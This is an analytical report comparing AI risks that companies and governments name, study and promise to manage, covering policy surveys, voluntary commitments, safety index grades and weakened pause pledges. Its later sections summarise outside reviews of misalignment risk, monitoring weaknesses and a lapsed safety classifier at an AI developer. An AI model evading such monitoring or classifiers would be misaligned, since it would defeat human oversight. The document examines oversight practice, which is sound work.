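1. **Which risks do companies and governments name and study?** Company policies name more risks than laws do, which helps the companies' defenders unless the extra risks are ones that nobody works on.
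2. **Do companies keep their safety promises?** Critics expect companies to drop a promise once it gets expensive, while defenders expect at least the leading companies to keep it.
3. **How do a product's risks reach the public?** Lawsuits and reputation can discipline a company only if somebody notices a fault and can connect it to the harm.
4. **What have governments done, and has it changed how companies behave?** People who want to compel companies need examples of rules that worked, and those who trust existing law expect new rules to add mostly cost.
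5. **Why do companies and governments give safety as much attention as they do?** If competition weakens both, handing the job from one to the other will achieve little.

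## Which risks companies and governments name and study

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) found that nine leading AI developers named more risks in their rules for users than the European Union, the United States and China did in their AI policies. This supports the view that companies do more than governments, but less than it seems to, because rules for users and laws for companies serve different purposes. More recent studies have looked at what big companies acknowledge in public, what government documents cover and what researchers publish. They suggest that companies and governments overlook some of the same risks, but the studies measure companies and governments in different ways.

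### Rules for users and laws for companies

AIR 2024 lists 314 distinct risks found in a line-by-line reading of eight government policies and 16 company policies, and sorts them into 45 categories, such as harassment and automated decision-making. The government policies were the EU's AI Act and its data protection law (the GDPR), five Chinese regulations, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The company policies were acceptable use policies, which tell users what they may not do with a model. They came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Cohere, Mistral, Stability AI, DeepSeek and Baidu.

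Together, the companies covered 44 of the 45 categories. The EU and China covered 23 each, and the American order covered 16 or 20 (the paper gives both figures). The AI Act had mandatory requirements for only seven of the EU's 23 categories. The rest came from the GDPR or from recitals, which explain a law's aims but aren't binding. The GDPR is also binding, so the figure of seven understates what European law required.

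Harm to workers was the only category that no company covered. Biden's order said that AI should not worsen job quality, encourage undue surveillance of workers or cause "harmful labor-force disruptions". A developer could easily forbid its customers to spy on their staff, but a rule against disrupting the labour market would be much harder to write because it might forbid much of what customers buy the model for.

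The main problem with the comparison is that an acceptable use policy binds users, while a law mostly binds companies. A developer that forbids its users to write malware mainly gives itself a reason to close their accounts. It doesn't commit to testing whether its model can write malware, or to holding the model back if it can. A law that requires the test costs the company money and may delay the model's release. The comparison counts the policy and the law equally, as one risk named, even though the law demands more of the company.

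The choice of documents also affected the result, sometimes in the companies' favor and sometimes against them. AIR 2024 left out Microsoft, Amazon, Alibaba and the Chinese company 01.AI because their policies were too general to add new categories, so the sample consists of companies with unusually detailed rules. It also left out ordinary criminal law. Governments banned fraud and child sexual abuse material long before chatbots existed, so their AI laws don't need to repeat those bans. But AIR 2024 also excluded the companies' safety frameworks, where developers write most about dangerous abilities.

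Even the total of 314 depends on how finely the researchers divided the risks. They combined each kind of privacy violation with each kind of sensitive data, which gave 72 risks, and did the same for discrimination, which gave 60. These combinations make up over 40 percent of the list.

Adding up all the companies also hides how much they differed. Only Stability AI, which makes image generators, had an explicit rule against non-consensual nudity, and only OpenAI had one against discouraging people from voting. Mistral had no rules on societal risks beyond a general ban on illegal content. OpenAI's longer rules do little for people who use Mistral's chatbot, because only Mistral's rules apply there.

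DeepSeek's list of forbidden uses covered more risks than any other company's. DeepSeek was the only company that served the EU, the United States and China, and some of its extra rules reflect Chinese censorship, such as a ban on "subverting state power". Two years later, the Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek a failing grade for its safety practices, which suggests that a company can forbid many uses and still do weak safety work.

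AIR 2024 used DeepSeek and Baidu as a case study of whether company policies follow the law. China's 2023 measures on generative AI services name 20 of the 45 categories, and both companies' policies covered more than 90 percent of those. The gaps were in unsafe autonomous operation and in advice in heavily regulated fields. The measures treat medical information, psychological counselling and critical infrastructure as areas of particular risk. The two companies instead made users "bear all risks" of relying on the service, including the risk that its answers are wrong.

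The close match suggests that a government can get companies to name the risks it cares about, but it is not proof, because the researchers did not compare the policies with versions from before the measures. Both companies readily forbade users to misbehave, but were less specific about areas where the model's own mistakes could hurt someone.

AIR 2024 describes policies as of mid-2024, and both companies and governments have changed theirs since. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's order, the only policy in the comparison that named harm to workers. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or later, as Saeri, Graham and colleagues note in *Unmitigated?* (2026). Companies can change their rules even faster. OpenAI dropped its explicit ban on military uses between the two versions of its policy that AIR 2024 examined.

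### What the largest companies acknowledge

Saeri and colleagues, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), studied which AI risks companies publicly acknowledge. They took the 100 largest listed companies in the world and 100 chosen at random from the next 900. Nearly all of these companies deploy AI, and only a few build general-purpose models. The researchers gathered 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, and searched them for 165 terms. A language model then sorted the matching passages by a list of 24 risks, and a person checked the result for every company and every risk.

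A company got credit for a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, whether or not it did anything about it. This is a low standard, and PepsiCo met it for "weapons and cyberattacks" by telling investors that AI might help hackers create malware. Even so, 32 of the 100 largest companies did not acknowledge any AI risk. The researchers estimate that the same is true of 62 percent of the largest 1,000, plus or minus about eight percentage points.

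Among the top 100 companies, 41 acknowledged discrimination as a risk, and 35 acknowledged weapons and cyberattacks. Between 25 and 29 companies acknowledged each of the next three risks, which were fraud, loss of privacy and the devaluation of human creativity. Judging by the quotations in the study, companies that mention the devaluation of creativity are mostly worried about copyright. Many of the passages describe dangers to the company itself, such as being hacked or sued, so they are weak evidence that it worries about anyone else.

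There were exceptions. The cosmetics company L'Oréal disclosed that a tool for identifying skin concerns worked less well on some skin tones. Palantir, which sells data software to governments, told Australia's government that "self-regulation will not be enough to combat profit motives".

The researchers also found that 71 of the top 100 companies reported at least one precaution. Only 68 had acknowledged a risk, so at least three companies reported precautions without naming a risk. Companies rarely linked a precaution to a particular risk, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the precaution is effective.

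Of the 13 general-purpose AI developers in the study, 11 (85 percent) acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only two (15 percent) acknowledged misalignment, or AI that doesn't do what people intend. The 13 include Google and Meta, but also Apple, the chipmaker AMD and China Mobile, for which general-purpose models are a sideline. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek are absent because they were not listed on a stock exchange when the researchers drew the sample in December 2025. The study also excluded the reports that developers publish about individual models, where much of their writing on dangerous behaviour appears.

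The 15 percent figure therefore shows little about the AI developers that people argue about most. Anthropic has since gone public, and the warning about insurers in its filing is the sort of statement that would count in the study. The study is much better evidence about large companies in general, which are adopting AI quickly and often say nothing about its risks.

Saeri and colleagues think companies' disclosures matter because disclosure can change conduct. When the United Kingdom required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, the companies cut them by about 8 percent relative to European peers. The comparison with AI is encouraging but imperfect, because investors can check whether tonnes of emissions fell, while a paragraph about misalignment gives them no similar measure to track.

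### What experts would put first

To see whether companies were naming the most important risks, the team used its own earlier survey of 272 specialists. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes the survey as a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The survey ran for three rounds in late 2025 and covered the same 24 risks. Experts estimated how much harm each risk in their own field would do by late 2030, first if nobody took new precautions against AI and then if companies and governments took practical, cost-effective ones.

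A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. Without new precautions, the experts put the chance of one at 10 percent or more for 18 of the 24 risks. They rated dangerous capabilities (AI abilities that could enable mass harm) highest, at 21.5 percent, just ahead of weapons and cyberattacks. With practical precautions, they still put five risks above 10 percent and none below 5 percent.

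These numbers are alarmingly high partly because of the definition, since AI could plausibly cause $100 billion in losses without killing anyone. In an earlier forecasting tournament that set the threshold at 800 million deaths, the estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 percent. The researchers say their results agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", so a 20 percent chance could be 2 percent. People who become experts on a danger also probably tend to think it is serious.

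The order of the risks is more useful than the percentages, though the experts gave the risks similar ratings. The average severity of the top five ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5.

How often companies acknowledged a risk did not follow the experts' order of severity. The rank correlation between how severe experts thought a risk was and how many of the top 100 companies acknowledged it was −0.16, where 1 means the two orders are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that they are reversed. The estimate is imprecise because there were only 23 risks to compare (the researchers dropped the welfare of AI systems, which the experts had found confusing). Its 95 percent interval runs from −0.54 to 0.28, so the data are compatible with companies tending to name milder risks and also with a weak tendency to name more severe ones.

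Companies did pay some attention to their own exposure. Experts rated how vulnerable each industry was to each risk, again from 1 to 5, and with each extra point companies were about seven percentage points more likely to acknowledge the risk. Banks, for example, were more likely than miners to mention fraud. But even where the experts thought an industry was extremely vulnerable, companies did not acknowledge the risk 77 percent of the time.

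The experts assigned the most responsibility for dealing with the risks to general-purpose AI developers and to governance bodies, meaning governments, regulators and those who set technical standards. The experts considered users and the public the most vulnerable. One expert thought governance bodies bore "extreme responsibility for managing these problems, even more than private companies". Anyone who uses the survey to criticise companies therefore has reason to apply it to governments too.

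### What government documents cover

The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research project at the same university, has used language models to classify more than 1,000 laws, regulations, standards and similar documents by the 24 risks. The documents come from an archive kept by the research centre CSET, and the current results use its contents as of 23 March 2026. According to the initiative, the documents most often covered security flaws in AI systems, governance failure, unreliable performance, privacy and lack of transparency. The least covered risks were the welfare of AI systems, interactions between multiple AI agents, the devaluation of human creativity, concentration of power and environmental harm.

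The table compares some of these results with those from Saeri and colleagues. The experts' column gives the chance of severe or catastrophic harm by 2030 without new precautions. Severe harm starts at around 100 deaths or $100 million in losses, which is why the percentages are so high. "Middle" means that a risk ranks between the five that government documents cover most and the five they cover least.

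| Risk | Experts' estimate | Top 100 companies | 13 general-purpose developers | Government documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 54% | 4% | 31% | Middle |
| Race to deploy | 53% | 0% | 0% | Middle |
| Concentration of power | 50% | 0% | 0% | Bottom five |
| Security flaws in AI systems | 44% | 15% | 69% | Top five |
| Loss of privacy | 44% | 26% | 69% | Top five |
| Environmental harm | 40% | 16% | 54% | Bottom five |
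| Discrimination | 39% | 41% | 85% | Middle |
| Misalignment | 39% | 2% | 15% | Middle |
| Devaluation of human creativity | 37% | 25% | 69% | Bottom five |

Concentration of power is the best evidence for the view that companies and governments neglect the same risks. Experts consider it one of the worst risks, but none of the 200 companies acknowledged it and few government documents cover it. The table may understate what governments can do about it, because competition law limits the power of large companies without mentioning AI. But competition law deals with markets, and the experts were also worried about political power.

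Companies mention human creativity relatively often, perhaps because many of them own copyrights, while governments rarely cover it. Both often cover privacy, which has long been a legal subject. The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests that documents may cover a risk more often when it fits an established regulatory concept.

This mapping can support only broad conclusions. Most of the documents are American, most of those are federal, and many are only proposals, so a bill that never passed can count as much as a law. The language models also tended to overstate coverage when a document used governance vocabulary, as almost any AI law does, so "governance failure" is in the top five at least partly by mistake. So far, researchers have compared five models with six human reviewers on just six documents, in a pilot described in CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, and a fuller validation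 is under way.

### The race to deploy

The race to deploy shows particularly well how much these results depend on where the researchers looked. This is the risk, also raised in Abiri's argument, that competing developers or states will release unsafe AI.

In the expert survey, the race tied for the highest average severity. Saeri and colleagues report a 16.6 percent chance that it leads to a catastrophe by 2030, with an interval from 12 to about 22 percent. Practical precautions would lower that chance to 7 percent, one of the largest falls for any risk. The fall may be large partly because the risk started high, but the experts may also believe that the race is easier to slow than people assume. They rated general-purpose developers' responsibility for it at 4.8 out of 5.

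Only one of the 200 companies acknowledged the race. Wolters Kluwer, a Dutch company outside the top 100 that sells information and software to professionals, warned that "some vendors may be tempted to cut corners or skip steps" to stay competitive, but it did not include itself among them.

The researchers did look for the subject, using the search terms "AI race", "AI arms race" and "competitive pressure". But they gathered most of the documents in January and February 2026 and let companies add more in June. That was before the heads of the largest developers published their plans for regulation and backed a slower pace. They also excluded interviews and speeches unless the company had published them as its official position.

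The leaders of AI companies have talked a great deal about the race since the summer, but the zero shows that their companies leave it out of the documents for which they are most accountable. A company that acknowledged the race in its annual report would come close to telling investors that it might release something unsafe to keep up.

AIR 2024 is not much help in comparing attention to the AI race, because it mainly classifies harmful uses of a model, and developers have no reason to forbid their users to race. Counting mentions of the race can also mislead, because governments often write about it as something to win. Biden's order, one of the government policies in AIR 2024, aimed both to make AI safer and to strengthen American leadership in AI abroad. In the MIT mapping, the race ranks somewhere in the middle of the 24 risks, but that rank doesn't show how many of the documents treat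 it as a danger.

### What companies and universities study

Studying a risk takes more staff and money than naming one. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. They came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, including Stanford and MIT. A language model classified 1,178 of them as being about safety and reliability. The researchers divided credit for joint papers by authorship, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. On that basis, the companies produced 1,527 papers on generative AI and the universities 3,578.

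The five AI companies do study safety. Safety research made up 16 percent of their papers, compared with 12 percent at the six universities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety and reliability work than any of the universities.

Corporate research increasingly focused on model alignment and on testing, most of which happens before release. Strauss and colleagues also searched the titles and abstracts of all the papers, not only the safety ones, for words connected with high-stakes uses and harms, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4 percent of the company papers and 6 percent of the university papers matched, so the two groups differed little on this measure.

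The companies' few papers were also unevenly spread across risks. They published 24 on factual and coding errors, about twice the universities' rate after adjusting for each group's total output, and eight on misinformation, about a third of the universities' rate. Unlike errors, which annoy paying customers, misinformation mostly harms other people.

Companies and universities both published little research on how chatbots influence their users, with six papers from companies and 16 from universities. These covered subjects such as persuasion and sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users even when this is untruthful or against their interests. None covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, although families were already suing the chatbot company Character.AI over teenagers who had become attached to its characters.

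These results weaken the case of people who defend companies by citing the long lists of risks in their policies, because the same companies rarely published papers on many of the harms to users and the public that those policies covered. But companies do more about some risks than they publish. The collection contained only four papers on moderation and filtering, for example, though developers rely on both in their products every day. Google DeepMind may also have become more reluctant to publish for competitive reasons.

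The method has gaps. A keyword search misses papers that discuss a subject in other words, and this one counted papers on spam as misinformation research. The researchers did not collect papers from Meta's website, and they left out the reports that OpenAI and Anthropic publish with new models, some of which discuss persuasion. The count stops in March 2025, before much of the litigation over ChatGPT, so it can't show whether the lawsuits have changed what companies study.

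Strauss and colleagues did not count research by governments, so their figures can't show whether governments study these harms more or less than companies do. The American institute's work with Scale AI on chemistry risks shows that some government research exists, but one example is not enough for a comparison.

Universities may have neglected to study real-world uses partly because they could not see them. Developers have records of what people ask their models, how the models answer and what goes wrong. Outside researchers mostly have news reports, public tests and a few collections of old conversations. Companies have good reason to keep their records private, because evidence that a model is biased or manipulative would help anyone suing them.

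Strauss and colleagues propose three levels of access. Academics would get limited samples with privacy protections, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. In return, companies would get some protection from lawsuits. They compare this to the treatment of American banks, which must report suspicious transactions to the government but can't be sued for reporting them in good faith. Amodei's promise of employee-level access for outside evaluators could be a step in this direction, if it covers how people use Claude as well as what Claude can do.

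## Whether companies keep their safety promises

Amodei's promise of access for outside evaluators is one of many public promises AI companies have made. The best-known set dates from July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies' record since then is a fairly direct test of the critics' claim that companies drop promises once keeping them gets expensive.

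### The White House commitments

The companies promised to attack their own models to find faults ("red-teaming") and to share what they learned about dangers with each other and with governments. They also promised to protect their model weights (the numbers that open-weight developers publish) and reward outsiders who reported weaknesses. Other commitments were to label AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on their models' abilities and limits, study societal risks, and support work on problems such as climate change. The White House did not set up a way to check whether the companies kept these promises.

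The most thorough check so far is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, published in August 2025. The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the White House's own wording, and looked for answers in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

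One of the 30 questions came from a promise to empower "trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with misuse and harmful content. A company got the point if its documents named such a team and showed that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Google and Inflection passed by building trust and safety checks into their launches and giving the teams a full range of tools to block malicious users. Amazon described training its employees in fairness and privacy, which wasn't enough. Anthropic had said that speeding up safety work was a key goal for the whole company, but it failed too because the researchers found nothing on what its trust and safety team could do. The team may have had the necessary resources or authority without Anthropic's web pages mentioning them.

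The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3 percent (25 of 30 questions), ahead of Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple scored lowest with 13. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, and the eight that followed in September averaged 45. So the companies' defenders are right that the leading developers do better than the rest, at least by these scores, though none got full marks.

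Companies did well on promises that also helped sell their products. All 16 described what their models could do, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent and 11 companies at zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9 percent, because Palantir has full marks in its table but zero in its text.) This is one of the more important promises, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the company's filters or monitoring. But some of the companies that scored zero hardly build models of their own and had few weights to protect.

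These scores measure disclosure, but only the commitment on public reports required companies to disclose anything. A company could have kept the other seven commitments in full and scored zero on them. A reward for reporting faults is useless if nobody knows about it, so the eight companies that scored zero for rewards probably deserved it. But silence about the security of model weights is much harder to interpret, because a detailed description of a company's defences would help attackers.

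Secrecy isn't a complete excuse even for security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each got two of the three security points by publishing fairly general statements. Anthropic, for example, wrote that it was introducing controls that need two people, a statement that would be of little help to a thief. Some evidence also suggests that better disclosure wouldn't have changed the overall pattern. A year after the first signing, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original companies how they had kept their promises, and six replied. The magazine found more progress on red-teaming and watermarks than on sharing information and reporting by outsiders.

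The scoring was also generous in places. Companies that don't make sound or pictures got full marks for labelling them, which gave Anthropic four points. Without those questions, its score would be 77 percent instead of 80. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child safety organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the promise had changed what a company did, because nobody knows how much of this work the companies would have done anyway.

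### Seoul and a fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Their main promise was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks by June 2026, but Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu (now Z.ai), which had both signed, had not. One of the institute's reviewers dismissed the signatures of companies without a framework as "generic and used only as a reference".

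OpenAI made a more unusual promise in July 2023, when it said that over the next four years it would use a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far for research into controlling AI much smarter than people. It disbanded the team in charge in May 2024, after both leaders had left, and Fortune reported that the team had never come close to getting its share. OpenAI could say that the deadline, July 2027, hasn't passed. Outsiders couldn't have checked the promise in any case, because they didn't know how much computing power OpenAI had in 2023.

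### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades companies' conduct whether or not they have promised anything. The summer 2026 edition of its index covers nine companies and 37 indicators, from bug bounties to protections for whistleblowers. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and from a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew about, weighing the indicators as they thought best. The institute averaged these grades within each of six areas, then averaged the six results to get each company's overall grade.

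| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | xAI | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | F | F | D- | F | F |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | C- | C- | F | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D- | D- | D | F | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F | D- | F | F | F |
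| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D | D | D | D- | D- |
| **Overall** | C+ | C | C | D+ | D- | D- | F | F | F |
| Overall, winter 2025 | C+ | C+ | C | D | D | D- | D | D | Not graded |

The institute's text and table differ in two places. The best grade for existential safety is C- in the text but D+ in the table, and OpenAI's overall grade is C+ in the text but C in the table. The grades above are from the table.

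Meta was the only company to improve on its previous grade, while OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek all fell. OpenAI's fall may not mean much, because its score of 2.28 was just below the 2.3 that a C+ is worth. The reviewers criticized xAI for "gaping holes" in its tests for dangerous abilities and cited reports that its chatbot had produced sexual images of children on a large scale. For the first time, xAI also failed to answer the survey.

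Existential safety covers a company's plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The reviewers found that even the three leading companies had "no explicit safety strategy" for this. The three companies scored above the rest because of their research and their support for outside researchers.

The institute's campaign for limits on AI affects what it measures. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. One of the seven reviewers founded Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. A company that considers existential risk exaggerated will do badly in an area that makes up a sixth of its overall grade. However, a rough calculation from the letter grades suggests that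 leaving this area out would raise Anthropic to about a B- and hardly change the order of the companies. The institute's politics may therefore explain the low grades, but probably not why Anthropic is ahead of Mistral.

Chinese companies have a better complaint about the index. The institute acknowledges that voluntary promises are common in the United States, while Chinese companies are more used to following government rules and draft standards. They may therefore publish fewer promises for reasons that have little to do with how careful they are. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation to correct for this, but they still marked Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek down for deferring to the government, which one reviewer called "complete passivity". Mistral's objection, that its customers add their own safeguards, is a weaker defence against a low grade for information sharing.

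Like the White House study, the index depends on what companies choose to reveal, and the institute has to assume that their reports are true. The reviewers' findings can also seem to conflict with a company's account. The reviewers say no company ran trials with human participants to measure how much the flagship models in the index could help someone do harm. But in October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had strong biological safeguards partly because of "concerning results in bio uplift trials", which are trials of that kind. He may have meant trials of other models.

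The index also records that, between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta reversed their earlier bans on military uses of their models. Anthropic kept limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. When the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of its model, Anthropic refused and lost the contract. This is some of the best evidence that a company will give up revenue to keep a limit it has set for itself.

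It was less clear whether Anthropic could tell if its customers respected those limits. In June 2026 an interviewer asked Amodei about the company's possible role in an American strike on an Iranian school, which reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used Claude, but he said the use did not violate the company's "red lines" because a human had made the final decision. It is hard to see how he could be confident of that without knowing more about how Claude was used.

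### Promises to pause

A pause commitment is harder to keep than most promises, because it applies just when a company has a powerful new model to sell. The institute criticises four developers for weakening their pause commitments, which they have mostly done by adding conditions about competitors.

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying a release whenever its models' abilities got ahead of its safety measures. It dropped that commitment in the third version of the policy, in February 2026. According to one of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, Anthropic now promises only to give "consideration" to a pause, depending on what competitors do.

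OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, rated models by how dangerous they remained with safeguards in place. The company would release only models that scored "medium" or lower, and would stop developing any that scored above "high". In April 2025, OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It reasoned that such a release would change the risks the world already faced. It promised to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and remain more protective than the other developer.

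In May 2024 Google DeepMind said it would pause release or development, or add other protections, if a model reached a warning threshold before the right safeguards were ready. In the February 2025 version of its policy, the company said its use of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, arguing that the safeguards would protect society only if every relevant company used them. The institute's reviewers consider the company's earlier pause commitments void.

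In its first framework, also from February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model if it posed a "critical" risk that the company could not reduce. The reviewers say Meta has since backslid too. They also criticise its framework for not disclosing thresholds and for giving the board no power over releases.

The companies could fairly say that they revised their policies openly, which is different from breaking them. But a promise to stop is only useful when stopping would hurt the company, so it means little if the company can rewrite it as that situation approaches. The revisions also seem to have done little damage to the companies' reputations. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the panel still gave Anthropic the best grade for safety frameworks.

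*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exchange about this between Amodei and the safety advocate Nathan Calvin. Calvin gave nine reasons to doubt Anthropic, including the new policy and a second, weaker compliance framework that puts no binding limits on how the company uses its models internally. Amodei replied that Anthropic needed the flexibility, and that its strategy of showing other companies they could build AI responsibly worked far better if Anthropic was at the frontier. On that view, a careful company that stopped alone would lose the influence that made it worth having.

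Amodei also listed things that Anthropic had done for safety at a high commercial cost, including the delay of its Mythos model, its refusal to sell to companies based in China, and its dispute with the Pentagon. Mowshowitz agrees that these were costly, but thinks that in several cases other considerations compelled Anthropic to act. The delay of Mythos is still a good example for Anthropic's defenders. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser, and Anthropic held it back when it could have been earning money. So a company can delay a model without a firm promise to do so, but a firm promise would have given some assurance about the next model.

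How much one company achieves by pausing alone depends on the danger. Suppose five developers each run an independent 1 percent chance of losing control of a model, with disastrous results. The chance of at least one disaster is then 4.9 percent, and if one developer stops, it falls to 3.9 percent. The others might speed up, which would cancel some of that benefit but not necessarily all of it. For misuse, a lone pause does little good if an equally capable model is available elsewhere, because someone who wants help with a pathogen can choose whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards. Making a promise to pause conditional on what competitors do is therefore much easier to justify for misuse than for loss of control.

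All of these promises also depend on someone deciding that a model has reached a threshold. The reviewers complain that companies rarely state their thresholds as numbers, so outsiders can't easily tell when a model has reached one. Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to the company's policy. Anthropic sets these thresholds itself and is the first to judge whether its models have crossed them.

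### What outside evaluators found at Anthropic

Anthropic has let outsiders check some of those judgements. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed parts of two of its risk reports. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR agreed with the claim but found that Anthropic's report did not support it. The report relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, which METR thought had too few participants and badly framed questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

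METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because its own tests suggested that the model, Claude Opus 4.6, was incapable of research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating such a field. Anthropic's conclusion was right, but the reasoning in its report was not a good basis for trusting it. Anthropic planned to revise the report in response.

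The August report was less reassuring about several dangers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about it on ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed an eleven-month gap, unnoticed at the time, in one of its classifiers (filters that screen for dangerous material). The disclosure is to Anthropic's credit, since a company that only wanted to look safe would have left it out. But the earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons had assumed that the filter was working, so anyone who relied on that rating was misled, though not deliberately.

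METR followed in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

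Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it, and did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after hearing from the company, but kept their conclusions. This counts in Anthropic's favour, although a reviewer who knows the company can block publication may write more cautiously from the start.

If Anthropic's models are safe mainly because they can't do serious damage, it matters a great deal how quickly they are improving. METR studied this from August to October for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, it interviewed around 15 Anthropic employees and looked at internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its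 models.

METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI helping with the research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It fell to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. Bot Mutiny reports that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

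In August, the public version of Anthropic's risk report gave a slightly different impression of how much AI was speeding up the company's research than the private version did. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. The public version said that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two, and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

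Anthropic's public statement omitted the doubt that readers most needed to know about, though the statement was not false and the private report also said that the central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company that promises to act at a threshold can keep that promise and still act late if, when in doubt, it assumes that it has not yet reached the threshold.

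Readers can't check most of this for themselves. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Redaction had been much less of an obstacle earlier in the year, when METR studied the risk of AI agents acting against their developers at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

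Anthropic's reason for the redactions is a good one if a faster race is dangerous, as Amodei says it is. But any company would give the same reason for protecting its trade secrets, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive counted. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Evaluators may soon see more, because METR began its work before Amodei promised evaluators wider access in September. Even if Anthropic fully keeps that promise, the public will depend on what the company allows evaluators to publish.

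## How product risks reach the public

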